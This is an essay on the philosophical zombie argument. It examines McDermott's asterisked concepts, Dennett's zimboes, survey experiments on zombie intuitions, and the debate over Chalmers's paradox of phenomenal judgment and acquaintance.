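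The visitor can't say anything that would help the zombie understand what he is missing, but a dualist would predict this. The zombie has to react just as a person would, and a person told that she had no experience would also ask what difference it made. So the conversation shows that nobody could explain the difference to a zombie, which is weaker than showing that there is no difference.

McDermott considers one possible difference between a person and a zombie. A person who suspects that she experiences nothing is wrong, whereas a zombie who suspects it is apparently right. He answers that a zombie can only *suspect that he *experiences nothing. If the zombie's word "experience" refers to anything, it refers to *E, and *E exists, so the zombie is wrong too. This is a good answer about what the zombie means, but the dualist can say in her own words, without an asterisk, that he experiences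 nothing, and by stipulation that is true.

### What the failed search proves

Whether step 4 is true depends on which properties we count, as with the experience-shaped hole. If we count only what a state does, *E matches experience by definition. If we count every property, the dualist will say that pain has a property *pain lacks, which is that it hurts. McDermott will reply that Harry's *pain *hurts. But he introduced the asterisk to leave open whether *hurting is really hurting, so he can't treat that question as settled.

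McDermott's list shows that *E has an asterisked counterpart of every property of experience, but his argument needs *E to have the properties themselves. A flight simulator shows how the two can differ. It has *altitude, *turbulence and *fuel, which affect one another and the instruments as the real ones do in an aircraft. Every entry in a pilot's log could have a matching entry for the simulator, even though the simulator never leaves the ground.

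McDermott could fairly say that the simulator supports his argument too. We can explain in ordinary words how *altitude differs from altitude, because we can talk about height without mentioning the instruments. The dualist can't do the same for pain. If she says that real pain feels awful, the zombie's *pain *feels *awful, and the same reply applies to anything else she adds.

But a difference can be real without being easy to state. Someone may see that two shades of green differ but be unable to describe how, except by pointing at each. She can prove that they differ by sorting samples, though, and nobody could sort zombies from people. The dualist says she needs only to grasp the difference between a pain and its absence, which she can do in her own case (how she knows that her own pain is not merely *pain is a separate matter). So McDermott has shown that the difference cannot be described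 in terms of what a state does. To conclude that the two concepts are the same, he must also assume that the concept of experience contains nothing beyond what a state does. Papineau, a physicalist, would deny that as firmly as a dualist would.

McDermott expects critics to call this behaviourism, because the evidence that zombies have *E seems to consist of noises and grimaces. He replies that the zombie also matches a person internally, event for event. This is right, and it answers the crude form of the charge. He also says he never assumed that these inner events were experience, but only invited readers to find a difference.

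McDermott's second reply is weaker because he "pleads guilty" to requiring that everything true be explainable by states and events that anybody could observe. He says he has to accept this requirement because assuming that zombies have a point of view of their own would beg the question. He is right not to assume that, but he could leave open whether they have one without requiring every truth to be explainable in public terms. A dualist thinks that experience can't be explained in those terms, so the requirement rules out her view from the start.

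McDermott illustrates the structure of his argument with a philosopher who is certain only of her own mind. Cognitive scientists tell her they have found a mind inside her skull. She insists on calling it her "$mind", because she regards her real mind as something she knows from within. Then somebody builds a scanner that lets her follow her $thoughts as they happen, and they match her thoughts perfectly. McDermott says she would then have strong evidence that the $mind is her mind.

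She would, but she would have learned it by observation, as chemists learned that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and her two concepts could stay as separate as before. McDermott notes that the scientists claim to have found her mind, while he claims only that the concept of a zombie and the concept of a person are the same. That difference makes the comparison less useful to him, because an observed match is evidence that two concepts refer to the same thing, and he needs to show that they are the same concept.

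### Lloyd's dilemma about zombie language

McDermott says that the paper closest to his own is *Twilight of the Zombies* by the philosopher Lloyd, who also used asterisks. In it, a man tries out a new scanner that detects feelings directly. He finds plenty in his family and friends, but when he pinches his arm and scans himself he finds none, so he is a zombie. He starts holding up a sign with a star on it whenever he uses a mental word about himself. Later he joins Zombies Anonymous, whose members leave their signs at the door because they all understand one another. He reports that the scanner has now checked the readers of his article and found 12,317 zombies and one human.

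No scanner could do this in a zombie world that copies ours in every physical detail, because it would show the same readings as the scanner here. Lloyd's serious point is about "Zombish", the language zombies speak, which sounds exactly like English. Either we can consistently reinterpret all its mental words so that what zombies say about themselves is true of beings with no experience, or we can't.

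Suppose we can. Then zombies are possible, but human psychology and zombie psychology consist of the same sentences and make the same predictions. Humans will understand the sentences in the human sense, and zombies in the zombie sense. Nobody can tell which language she speaks, and everyone will claim to be human. There may also be many types of zombie, one for each consistent way of assigning the asterisks, such as "color zombies" who lack only the experience of colour. Lloyd concludes that scientists can get on with explaining consciousness, because any theory they confirm for humans will be equally well confirmed for zombies.

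If we can't, the description of a zombie contains a contradiction, and zombies are logically impossible. Lloyd borrows an example from Larry Hauser, in which a zombie chemist calls a press conference to announce a new element, Zombesium. Discovering something arguably requires noticing it, and a zombie notices nothing, yet no one else seems to have discovered Zombesium.

A dualist can easily answer this example by saying that the chemist discovered the element because he was the first to isolate it, record it and tell people, and that none of this requires experience. Lloyd says only that *perhaps* some words can't be treated consistently, and he doesn't give an example of one that can't.

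The other possibility is that zombies are harmless, and Lloyd is right that they are harmless to laboratory work. But the zombie argument requires only that zombies be possible, so a theory could pass every test without refuting the argument. Lloyd compares the zombie problem to the worry that one might be dreaming, which nobody can rule out and no scientist needs to. That comparison suits a worry about what we can know, but Chalmers's argument is about what exists.

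McDermott thinks Lloyd's conclusion can be stated slightly more strongly, and he needs the stronger version because Lloyd's does not rule out the possibility of zombies.

### Qersons and antimatter

Lloyd's narrator complains that humans shouldn't look down on zombies. Humans may have experiences, but zombies have starred experiences, which humans lack, so perhaps the humans should carry the signs. This can't be right if the zombie is an exact physical copy of a human. Whatever physical state Harry is in when he bangs his knee, his human twin is in the same state when he bangs his, so the twin has *pain too. A physicalist says that the twin's *pain is his pain, and a dualist says that he has both *pain and pain, but on either view the zombie has nothing that the twin lacks.

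McDermott also answers an objection from Block, who observed that the concept of antimatter is the same as the concept of matter, though antimatter isn't matter. Similarly, zombies and people might fall under one concept and still be different. McDermott grants the point. He defines a "qerson" as a being exactly like a person except that it is not a person. If some qersons turned up, he says, he would have to agree that they weren't persons. He claims only that zombies are related to persons as qersons are. Someone could write enormous novels about zombies, he argues, and never find anything to distinguish them from persons except that they aren't persons.

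The obvious objection is that "lacks experience" already *is* a difference, and McDermott replies that it is only a difference of this trivial sort. I think this is the least convincing part of his argument, and the examples show why.

The relation between persons and qersons is symmetric, since a person is exactly like a qerson except for not being a qerson. The relation between matter and antimatter is nearly the same. A positron, the antimatter version of an electron, has the same mass and the opposite charge. It isn't an electron with something missing, whereas a zombie, as the dualist describes it, is a person with something missing.

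We also can't learn what a qerson lacks from the word "qerson". We can give "lacks experience" more content, because we learned the word "experience" without reference to zombies. A patient at the dentist knows what it is for a tooth to hurt and then, after an injection, to stop hurting. McDermott could correctly reply that the injection also removes the *pain, since the patient stops wincing and forgets about the tooth, and that none of us has ever met one without the other. But we can have separate concepts of two things that always occur together. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, having a heart and having kidneys are different concepts.

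Allowing that zombies are "trivially" conceivable raises a further difficulty. Chalmers's first premise requires only that zombies be conceivable, even trivially, so if the trivial zombie really lacks experience, the premise is true. McDermott has to say that whoever conceives of it has described a being with experience and merely refused to use the word "experience". For that he needs step 4 again, in the sense that the dualist rejects.

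Antimatter also shows how a search for differences can mislead. Physicists once knew of no way to tell people in a distant galaxy, using words alone, whether we are made of matter or antimatter. In the 1960s they found that a particle, the long-lived neutral kaon, decays slightly more often into positrons than into electrons, so we can now say that our atoms contain the less common product. No such discovery is possible about zombies, because they are physically identical to us by stipulation.

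### Have people imagined the wrong creature?

Dennett reaches a conclusion like McDermott's by looking at what people do when they claim to imagine a zombie. He introduced the zimbo, a zombie that reflects on its own states, as a trap. Any zombie that behaves like one of us must be a zimbo, because we can ask it what it was like to answer the previous question, and then what it was like to answer that one. He thinks zimboes can do everything that believers in zombies attribute to consciousness. If so, believers must admit either that some zombies are conscious or that they don't mean anything familiar by "consciousness". He compares the second option to a sports trade for a "player to be named later".

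McDermott argues that philosophers who say they can conceive of zombies always end up imagining something less capable than a person. Todd Moody described a planet of zombies and argued that they would not develop our vocabulary for the mind. Flanagan and Polger corrected several of his mistakes, but still called it "highly unlikely" that such a vocabulary would evolve there. Yet it would be exactly as likely to evolve among zombies as among people. Dennett's students made a similar mistake when they supposed that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but wouldn't be upset by the memory.

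Dennett suggests that anyone who thinks she has found a difference between people and zombies should ask whether the same difference separates zimboes from simpler zombies. "It wouldn't dread the dentist" fails this test, because a zimbo would *dread the dentist and a simpler zombie wouldn't. "It wouldn't hurt" passes, since by stipulation neither of them hurts. Dennett will say that hurting consists of the dread, the memories and the complaints, but that is his theory of pain, and someone can reject it without being careless.

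Cottrell (1999), who sides with Dennett, admits that Chalmers avoids the slip. He objects that repeating "normal behaviour, nothing inside" without contradicting oneself is not the same as conceiving of anything. We can draw a unicorn, and we can plan a film about a man who behaves normally until a surgeon opens his skull and finds sawdust. But a properly made film about a zombie would be indistinguishable from one about an ordinary man.

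Cottrell therefore proposes an easier exercise, which is to imagine a man who has lost all visual experience but can still do everything sighted people do. Unlike a zombie, he tells us about the loss. He looks out of the window and describes lemon-yellow leaves, long shadows on the grass and the sun glancing off parked cars, then adds that he can't see any of it. Cottrell can't imagine believing that last claim, and doubts that anyone who can't imagine this case can imagine a complete zombie.

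Most readers will probably share his reaction, but it concerns whether we would believe the man. A dualist may doubt him too, since she can hold that laws of nature tie visual experience to a working visual system. The film couldn't show an ordinary toothache either. It could show a man holding his jaw, and we don't conclude from this that toothache is inconceivable.

### What people make of the story

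Dennett's charge is partly a claim about psychology, so experiments can test it. Fischer and Sytsma, in *Zombie Intuitions*, suspected that the word "zombie" itself contributes to the intuition that zombies lack experience. In a sample of American English, the word had its Hollywood sense in more than 80% of uses. Readers may know that the philosopher's zombie doesn't have a rotting body but still assume, from the films, that it feels nothing.

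In a preliminary study, a quarter of the participants either called the same story both conceivable and contradictory or denied that it was either, so the researchers couldn't simply ask people whether zombies are conceivable. In the main experiment, they instead asked people to imagine scientists copying a person's body and brain molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read about a "zombie" and half about a "duplicate", in otherwise identical stories. Participants then rated statements about the copy from 1 (total disagreement) to 7.

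Of 638 eligible native English speakers with little or no training in philosophy, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension. To see who could conceive of a philosophical zombie, Fischer and Sytsma looked at the 188 who positively agreed that the copy had the same brain and behaviour. These are the percentages who denied that it was conscious:

| Statement denied | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
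|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

The word made a difference, most clearly on the second statement. The gap on the first is less certain, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 on the usual two-sided test. The gap on the last is small enough to be due to chance. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that most lay people can't conceive of them at all.

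The first conclusion supports Dennett, but it does little to weaken the zombie argument, because Chalmers can state it without the word "zombie". The second is open to doubt because, as Liu (2022) objects in *All is Dark Inside*, the story never says that the darkness concerns experience. "Dark" can also mean sinister or gloomy, and in one of the preliminary studies people attributed conscious experiences to beings who were "all dark inside". Participants who couldn't make sense of the phrase may have ignored it and answered as they would about any exact copy of a person. Liu suggests saying instead that the lights are on but nobody is home.

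Fischer and Sytsma anticipate this objection by citing an earlier study by Peressini, which avoided the metaphor. Only 8% of his students thought that a medical procedure could remove their inner experience without affecting their brain or behaviour, and 12% thought that a physically identical person with no inner experience was possible. Liu answers that the students may have been thinking about what our laws of nature allow.

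Frankish (2022), in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, makes a related objection, even though he is a physicalist and likes the result. To conceive of a philosophical zombie, one must imagine a "bare" duplicate, which has only the original's physical properties. Because the story is set in our own future, participants probably imagined a "rich" duplicate, which also has whatever normally accompanies those properties under our laws. Many dualists would also expect a copy made under our laws to be conscious, so we can't use that answer to decide whether they or the physicalists are right about zombies.

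The fourth statement in the table is the closest of the four to what philosophers mean by experience, but people's answers to it were only weakly related to their answers to the others. So many participants may not have had the philosophers' notion in mind.

Other experiments suggest that people have no single settled view. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, reports studies of a different thought experiment. Mary, an expert on the science of colour vision, has lived in a black-and-white room and sees a red rose for the first time. In one study, with 57 participants, people thought that seeing the rose would transform her and would show up in a scan of her brain. They did not expect either effect when an artist learned the science of colour. In another study, with 29 participants, people expected a conscious glimpse of the rose to show up in the brain more than a subliminal one.

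Berent concludes from this that people regard Mary's experience as physical, whereas the zombie story encourages them to regard experience as something separate by contrasting mind with body. She didn't test the zombie story. A dualist also expects experiences to show up in brain scans, so the ratings don't show that people take experience to *be* a brain process.

In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, participants sorted words for body and mind as quickly as they could, and were faster when "mind" was paired with "airy" than with "solid", even if they said they were physicalists. *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions* includes a task closer to the zombie story, in which people judged that a copy of a person's body would be less likely to keep her thoughts than her emotions and actions. Many philosophers would expect the reverse, since they find thought easier than feeling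 to explain by what a brain does.

Frankish adds that even a clear result would show only how people conceive of consciousness, which might be nothing like what consciousness is. If so, the surveys don't count against physicalism, but they could still count against McDermott, whose claim is about the concept. If people understood the instruction to imagine a bare duplicate and still judged, after long reflection, that it might feel nothing, he would have to explain why their concept of a zombie had not become the concept of a person. These experiments didn't test his claim about thorough reflection, because they recorded answers given within minutes.

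## A zombie that reasons about its own experience

In Raymond Smullyan's story "An Unfortunate Dualist", from *This Book Needs No Title* (1980), a man believes that mind and body are separate substances. He is so miserable that he wants to die, but he doesn't want to hurt anyone by killing himself, and he fears punishment in the next life. Somebody discovers a drug that destroys the soul and leaves the body working exactly as before, and he decides to take it. The night before he plans to buy it, a friend who knows how much he suffers injects him with the drug while he sleeps. In the morning his body gets up without a soul, buys the drug, takes it and waits. Then it complains that the drug hasn't worked, saying that it obviously still has a soul and is suffering as much as ever.

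We should expect this complaint, because a drug that changed what the man said about his soul would also have changed how his body worked. Descartes would have denied that such a drug could exist, since he thought the soul helps produce speech. But someone who thinks zombies are possible can't dismiss the story so easily, and she also has to explain how she knows that nobody has injected her.

The philosophers' zombie is in the same position as Smullyan's man. When McDermott lists everything that a zombie *feels, a dualist can answer that the feeling itself is missing. She has a harder time saying what is wrong with the zombie's *reasoning, because the zombie argues for dualism in the same words she does.

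### Why we say that we are conscious

Most people assume that they talk about their pains because they have them. In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks us to close our eyes, concentrate on our own awareness and say aloud, "I am aware that I am aware." When we do this, our awareness seems to make our lips move.

Chalmers thinks we can explain the movement without it. In a passage from his 1996 book that Yudkowsky quotes, he describes his zombie twin, who writes chapter after chapter about consciousness, professes a love of deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. Chalmers's reasoning about the twin goes roughly like this:

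1. The zombie's remarks about experience have a complete physical explanation.
2. The same physical processes occur in his human twin.
3. So the same explanation accounts for the human's remarks.
4. The explanation doesn't mention experience, because the zombie has none.
5. So we can explain why people say that they have experience without mentioning experience.

Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. A phenomenal judgment is a judgment about one's own experience. He finds the paradox "at once delightful and disturbing", but not obviously fatal to his view.

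A physicalist will reject step 4. If pain is a process in the brain, an explanation that mentions the process has mentioned the pain under another name. An interactionist, who agrees with Descartes that experience affects the body, will reject step 3 because she thinks experience helps cause what we say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that believers in zombies may take this view of our world, but that it seems to conflict with the evidence that physical events have physical causes. She must also suppose that in the zombie world the same nerve cells fire at the same moments without any help from experience.

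The paradox is therefore a problem mainly for dualists who accept that physics explains every bodily movement. Yudkowsky compares them to a chemist who says that fires release a substance called phlogiston, but that phlogiston has no effect on anything, so something else must explain how a fire melts snow. On their view, experience doesn't explain why we talk about experience, and he asks why they don't let it have effects, as Descartes did.

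This is a good reason to dislike the dualist's theory, but it doesn't expose a contradiction in it. For that, we would need to show that idle experience conflicts with something else the dualist believes.

### Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge

Sydney Shoemaker tried to show this in 1975. He started from a claim that dualists usually insist on, which is that each of us knows that she has experience. His target was the idea of a state that does everything pain does but has no feel. In outline, he argued:

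1. Suppose that a state could have all the causes and effects of pain but no feel.
2. One effect of pain is the belief that one is in pain.
3. So the state without a feel would produce the same belief.
4. So people would have the belief whether or not their state had a feel.
5. So nobody could know, by attending to her own pain, that it has a feel.
6. But we do know this, so there could be no such state.

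Unlike McDermott's search for a missing property, this argument doesn't require anyone to describe the difference between pain and *pain. A dualist who holds that the difference is indescribable must still explain how she knows which of the two she has.

Ned Block replied in 1980 that step 5 doesn't follow. Suppose one clock runs on a spring and another on a battery, and both keep perfect time. The spring still drives the first clock, even though the second works without one. Similarly, the feel of pain may cause our belief that we are in pain, even if something else causes the matching belief in a creature that feels nothing. We would then know about our pain in the ordinary way, through its effects on us.

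Shoemaker defended his conclusion in 1981. One argument for it concerns whatever replaces the feel in the other creature. If the replacement makes the creature believe it is in pain and lets it distinguish a burn from a bruise, why isn't it an unfamiliar kind of feel? If the answer is that it isn't made of the same stuff as ours, we are using "feel" as we used "Anna" in the football example, for one particular occupant of a role. If the answer is that it doesn't hurt, the creature has a false belief about its own pain, and we must again ask how we know that our own belief is true.

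In 2006 Michael Tye returned to the dispute on Shoemaker's side. He denied that something could duplicate all the functions of a normal person's mental states and have no experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among philosophers who think zombies are not really conceivable.

Block's reply works only for a creature that differs from us somewhere inside, as the two clocks differ from each other. A physical zombie has the same parts as a person, so nothing in him could have replaced the feel. Whatever produces the zombie's belief is also present in his human twin, and is enough to produce the belief there too. So if the feel contributes anything to the human's belief, it is a second cause of a belief he would have had anyway. Shoemaker's argument therefore threatens the zombie of the conceivability argument more than it threatens the creatures Block was defending.

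The dualist can still question the assumption that we can know about something only if it affects us. We can know from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, although the storm hasn't caused the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The dualist may say that a brain process similarly causes both the pain and the belief that one is in pain, and that a law of nature ensures that the two occur together.

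But we trust barometers because people have compared their readings with the weather. No one could compare their beliefs about pain with their pains without already having some other way of knowing about the pains. So the common cause would explain why the dualist's belief is true, but not what entitles her to hold it.

### Is the zombie lying?

Suppose a woman smells coffee and says, "I am conscious of that lovely small." Her zombie twin says the same. The philosopher Nigel Thomas asked whether the zombie is lying, making a mistake, saying something true, or saying nothing that could be true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks believers in zombies will get into serious trouble whichever answer they choose. The trouble is different for each answer. In *Zombie killer*, Thomas (1998) concludes that zombies are not conceptually possible.

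If the zombie is lying when she says she is conscious, she believes that she isn't and wants to mislead us. That belief and that aim would have to show up somewhere in her brain, or at least in what she would do if she thought nobody could hear. But her human twin's brain is in the same state, and the human has no such belief or aim. Hardly anyone will say that the zombie is lying, because the human would then also be trying to lie, even though what she says is true.

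The more natural view is that the zombie is sincere but wrong, and Chalmers calls most of his own zombie twin's claims about experience "utterly false". If so, we have to accept that a healthy brain can produce a confident and completely false belief that one is conscious. The woman's brain produces her belief in exactly the same way. She can't defend it by saying she thought about it carefully, because her twin was just as careful.

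Perhaps the zombie is right instead, because she means something different by "conscious". As McDermott suggested about the word "experience", a zombie's word may refer to the physical states that play the role of experience. Then she is not deluded when she says "I am conscious", because her statement is true. But this makes it hard to explain how our own word could refer to anything else. We learned "conscious" from the same sounds in the same circumstances as she did, and our brains responded in the same way. If the causes of our usage determine what a word refers to, then our word refers to the physical states too, and dualists have never referred to the further experience they believe in.

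The last answer is that the zombie's sentence is neither true nor false, because "conscious" has no meaning when she uses it. But her use of the word follows rules. She applies it to people who are awake and not to people under anaesthetic, and she can follow an argument that contains it. We could say that the word has a meaning in ordinary use, as when a doctor asks whether a patient is conscious, and lacks one only when zombie philosophers use it for experience. We would still have to explain what gives the word a meaning when philosophers in our world use it that way, since whatever does so has no effect on how we use it.

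None of these answers is self-contradictory. A dualist can say that the zombie is wrong, or that the zombie's word means something different or nothing, provided that something other than physical causes gives our words their meaning and supports our beliefs. To answer Thomas's question, the dualist must say what that something is.

### Attending to something that has no effects

Robert Kirk, who used zombies to argue against physicalism in the 1970s, came to think they are inconceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his arguments about what it takes to be in touch with one's own experience.

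Suppose a zombie world is conceivable. It lacks only something non-physical, so we should be able to conceive of adding that ingredient and making its people conscious. But every movement in that world already has a physical cause, so the experiences we add can't have any effects. Kirk thinks the idea of conscious people with inert experiences contains a contradiction, and that the zombie world is therefore inconceivable as well.

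Conscious people can attend to their experiences, think about them, compare them and remember them. Each of these involves a series of changes, each of which causes others. If experiences are inert, they can't take part in such a series, so the brain must carry it out alone. But the brain would then be related to experiences in only two ways. It would cause them (or at least run parallel to them), and its activity would have the same structure as they do. Kirk argues that neither relation would let anyone attend to an experience or remember it.

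Imagine that a woman's brain sends signals to a screen in a locked room. The screen shows a moving picture that matches her visual processing point for point, but nothing on it ever affects her. She could live like this for years and never be in touch with the picture. Kirk thinks she would be no more in touch with her experiences if they were inert.

Memory makes the difficulty plainer. Today she says that her toothache is worse than yesterday's. Her brain compares its present state with a trace left by yesterday's state. Yesterday's ache didn't leave that trace, and the comparison would have had the same result without the ache.

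A dualist can avoid the argument by denying that experience is added to an already complete physical world. According to Russellian monism, experience or something like it underlies physical properties, so it isn't an extra thing with no effects. But then a complete physical copy of a person won't be a zombie.

Someone who does think of experience as an addition will object to the comparison with the screen. The picture on the screen isn't the woman's experience, so we ask how she could get in touch with it. But her toothache already belongs to her, and a toothache that nobody felt would not be a toothache. Perhaps having an experience is already a way of being in touch with it, so no signal has to pass from the ache to her. Chalmers builds his answer on this idea.

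### The dualist's answer: acquaintance

Chalmers says that we are acquainted with our experiences. Acquaintance is a direct relation to something, with no causes or evidence in between. A woman knows from the smell that there is coffee in the kitchen, but she doesn't need further evidence to know that she is smelling something. According to Chalmers, having the experience is enough to justify her belief that she has it.

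The zombie believes, or *believes, that he too smells coffee, but he has no experience to justify the belief. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers considers the objection that the person's belief and the zombie's must be equally well supported because the same physical events lie behind them. He replies that this may be true of their brains, but if dualism is right, a person is more than her brain, and the question is whether *she* is justified.

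Besides answering the worry about evidence, Chalmers has to explain how her belief can be about the experience at all. To do this, Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes several ways that someone looking at a red apple can think about the quality of her experience. She can think of it as the quality that red things normally cause in her community, as the one they normally cause in her, or as "this quality", whatever it turns out to be. She can also think of it directly, in terms of what it is like, using what Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept.

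Chalmers uses Mary, the scientist brought up in a black-and-white room, to show that the pure concept is different from the rest. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what quality red things cause in other people. She also learns something when she thinks that *this* quality is *such-and-such*, where "such-and-such" stands for what she has just discovered red to be like. If "this quality" and "such-and-such" expressed the same concept, her thought would be as empty as "this is this". Chalmers compares her to a man whose friend promises to show him her favourite shape. The man learns something when he thinks "this shape is a circle", because "this shape" could have picked out a square.

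On Chalmers's account, the experience itself is part of the pure concept, and so part of any belief that uses that concept. Similarly, a paint manufacturer's card might have the words "our new shade is this one" beside a dab of paint. The card specifies the shade by containing a sample of it, not because the paint causes the card to be about that shade. Without the dab, the card would have the same words but would no longer specify a colour.

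The zombie's belief has the same physical causes as the woman's and leads to the same remarks, but it has nothing in place of the experience that her belief contains. He therefore lacks her evidence, and his belief is not quite the same as hers.

This gives the dualist a reply to Shoemaker, who claims in step 3 of his argument that a state without a feel would produce the same belief as pain does. If the feel is part of the belief, a state without a feel produces at most a belief that leads to the same words. The dualist can also reply to Thomas that our word "conscious" gets its meaning from something the zombie doesn't have.

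Physicalists can agree with much of this. Papineau also holds that phenomenal concepts contain experiences, but he thinks experiences have effects like anything else in the brain. He can therefore explain how people attend to and remember their experiences without facing the paradox.

The dualist's account works less well for memory than for present experience. A woman's belief about a toothache she has now may contain the ache itself, but yesterday's ache is over and can't be part of her belief about it. She may imagine a faint copy, but her brain produces the copy from a physical trace, and she can't tell from her acquaintance with it whether it resembles the original. As with the barometer, the dualist has to rely on laws of nature to make the copy accurate, and so has a good answer to Kirk about attending to an experience but only a partial one about remembering or comparing experiences.

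Philosophers also disagree about how much acquaintance can justify. Chalmers thinks that only acquaintance can make our beliefs about experience certain, so he prefers it to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Bayne argues in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments* that Chalmers can't sustain the claim about certainty. An old example suggests why someone might doubt it. If we glance at a hen with forty-eight speckles, all of the speckles may appear in our experience, but we would only be guessing if we said that there were forty-eight. Having an experience doesn't guarantee that we describe it correctly. But to distinguish herself from a zombie, the dualist needs only the much weaker belief "I am having some experience or other".

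### Can the zombie give the same answer?

McDermott objects that a zombie could be "dead certain" that Chalmers's argument works for him. The zombie will say that he has direct access to his experiences and that having them justifies his beliefs. He will pity the imaginary zombies who lack this advantage.

McDermott quotes a related question from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who assumes that his readers know they are not zombies and asks *how* they know it. Someone who looks into a refrigerator becomes aware of milk and eggs. She can learn from them what is in the refrigerator, but not that she is aware of them. Dretske thinks that when she looks inward, she likewise can't learn from anything she finds there that she is aware of it.

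The dualist will answer that Dretske is looking for evidence in the wrong place. Her awareness is itself her evidence that she is aware, and she doesn't infer this from something else she has noticed, such as a mark on the milk or a tag on the pain.

The zombie will give the same answer, but that doesn't make it a bad one. A drunk man may sincerely insist that he is sober, but a sober woman can still know that she is. She can be in a better position to judge than he is, even if he would describe his own position in the same words. So McDermott is right that the defence of acquaintance wouldn't help anyone tell zombies from people, but Chalmers claimed only that people have a kind of evidence that zombies lack.

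The comparison with the drunk man still leaves a problem, because the woman's sobriety improves her thinking. She can remember how many drinks she has had and notice whether she is steady on her feet, and she would do both worse if she were drunk, even if she didn't realise it. On the dualist's view, experience doesn't improve anyone's thinking in this way, so a person with experience and a zombie write down the same sentences in the same order.

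Yudkowsky divides Chalmers into an inner self, who has the experiences, and an outer self, the physical processes that move his fingers. The outer Chalmers wrote the book, and would have written it in the zombie world too. So the outer Chalmers has no good reason for what he writes about experience, and the book could be true only by what Yudkowsky calls a miracle.

"Miracle" is too strong a word, because a dualist thinks that laws of nature attach experiences to brains like ours, so it is no accident that people who say they have experience do have it. But she can't explain why those laws make our experiences match what we say about them. The laws could have attached pain to the brain states that make us say we are enjoying ourselves, and we would still have said so. If physicalism or Descartes's dualism is true, pain causes our talk about pain, so this question doesn't arise.

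The division between inner and outer selves also affects what we can learn from one another. If a woman would have made the same remarks without any experience, a listener can't treat them as a sign of experience unless he already trusts the laws that connect the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers will reject the idea of zombies for this reason. Keith Campbell instead thought this consequence counted in favour of his view, because we really are ignorant of other people's minds.

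The dualist's answer also rests on an assumption. Chalmers says at the start of his paper that he will assume some duplicates without experience are coherently conceivable, and that readers who disagree may want to stop there. He is entitled to assume this for his purpose, which is to rebut arguments against it. His account shows that someone who believes in zombies can explain what they lack without contradicting herself. It doesn't give McDermott a reason to believe in them, because McDermott doubts that the card with the paint differs at all from the card without it.

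### Does a zombie have reasons?

If the zombie's belief about his experience isn't quite like ours, we may also wonder about his other beliefs, such as his apparent belief that Paris is in France. Mărășoiu (2016) observes that people who characterise mental life in terms of conscious experience tend to deny that zombies have a mental life. Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, reaches this conclusion by asking what it is to have a reason.

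Smithies accepts that a zombie can represent things. In the Titchener illusion, a coin appears to be the wrong size, but when people reach for it their fingers open to the right width. According to a well-known theory of vision, one pathway in the brain produces the misleading experience, while another represents the coin's size correctly and guides the hand without producing any experience. Smithies thinks that a zombie could have unconscious representations like this for everything it does.

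But representing isn't reasoning. The visual system takes a two-dimensional image from each eye and produces a representation of solid objects, by steps rather like those of an inference. If it goes wrong, we may say that it has malfunctioned, but we wouldn't call it unreasonable. We do say that of people who ignore evidence or jump to conclusions. Smithies thinks that only consciousness can explain this difference:

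1. All cognitive states, such as beliefs, are representations that play a rational role, which means that they give someone reason to think one thing rather than another.
2. Representations play a rational role only if they are conscious or get their identity from their relations to conscious states.
3. So all cognitive states are conscious or get their identity from such relations.

On this view, a belief is a disposition to make a conscious judgment. Someone can believe that Paris is in France while she is asleep, because she would consciously judge it true if the question came up. A zombie never makes a conscious judgment, so he has no beliefs and doesn't reason.

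Smithies uses Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers to question the common first thought that belief can be defined by what it makes us do. These creatures are rooted to the ground on another planet and take a deep interest in the local weather, but they can't behave in any way. If we can conceive of them as having beliefs about the weather, then belief doesn't consist in a tendency to behave. They are the reverse of zombies, who do everything that believers do but have no experience.

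This would strengthen the dualist's reply to the paradox. The zombie Chalmers wouldn't be reasoning at all when he writes his chapters, so we needn't worry that reasoning as careful as ours could lead to such a large mistake.

However, Smithies's main example for step 2 doesn't really fit the zombie. In the example, a woman's language system uses a rule of grammar that she isn't disposed to judge true. She also believes that if the rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If the stored rule led her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, her conclusion would be unreasonable. This seems right, but she couldn't say why she had drawn the conclusion, or reconsider the rule if someone challenged it. A zombie could state the rule, cite textbooks and withdraw his conclusion if the textbooks proved unreliable. So the example may show only that a person must be able to state and examine a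 reason, which depends on how her mind works, whether or not she has any experience.

Smullyan's story supports the same conclusion. The man without a soul takes the drug, waits as long as he should, checks whether he feels different and concludes that it has failed. Most readers would call this a reasonable inference with a false conclusion. Smithies would have to say that it is neither reasonable nor unreasonable, and that we judge it only because we can't help imagining the man as conscious.

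Smithies allows that other definitions of belief may be useful for other purposes. Chalmers suggested in 1996 that we could remove experience from the concept of belief and keep a "pseudobelief" that still largely explains what people do. So the disagreement is partly about which concept to call "belief". Smithies insists that it isn't only about that, because he thinks pseudobeliefs would leave out reasons.

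Smithies later defended this role for experience in a book, *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests framing its thesis as a question about what we have that zombies lack. The philosopher Thomas Raleigh has raised two difficulties. In *Book Symposium*, he notes that Smithies accepts unconscious representations because our best scientific theories need them, and wonders whether the same reason would support calling zombies rational. A psychologist who explained a zombie's behaviour by its representations would probably also want to say that the zombie changed its mind because of new evidence.

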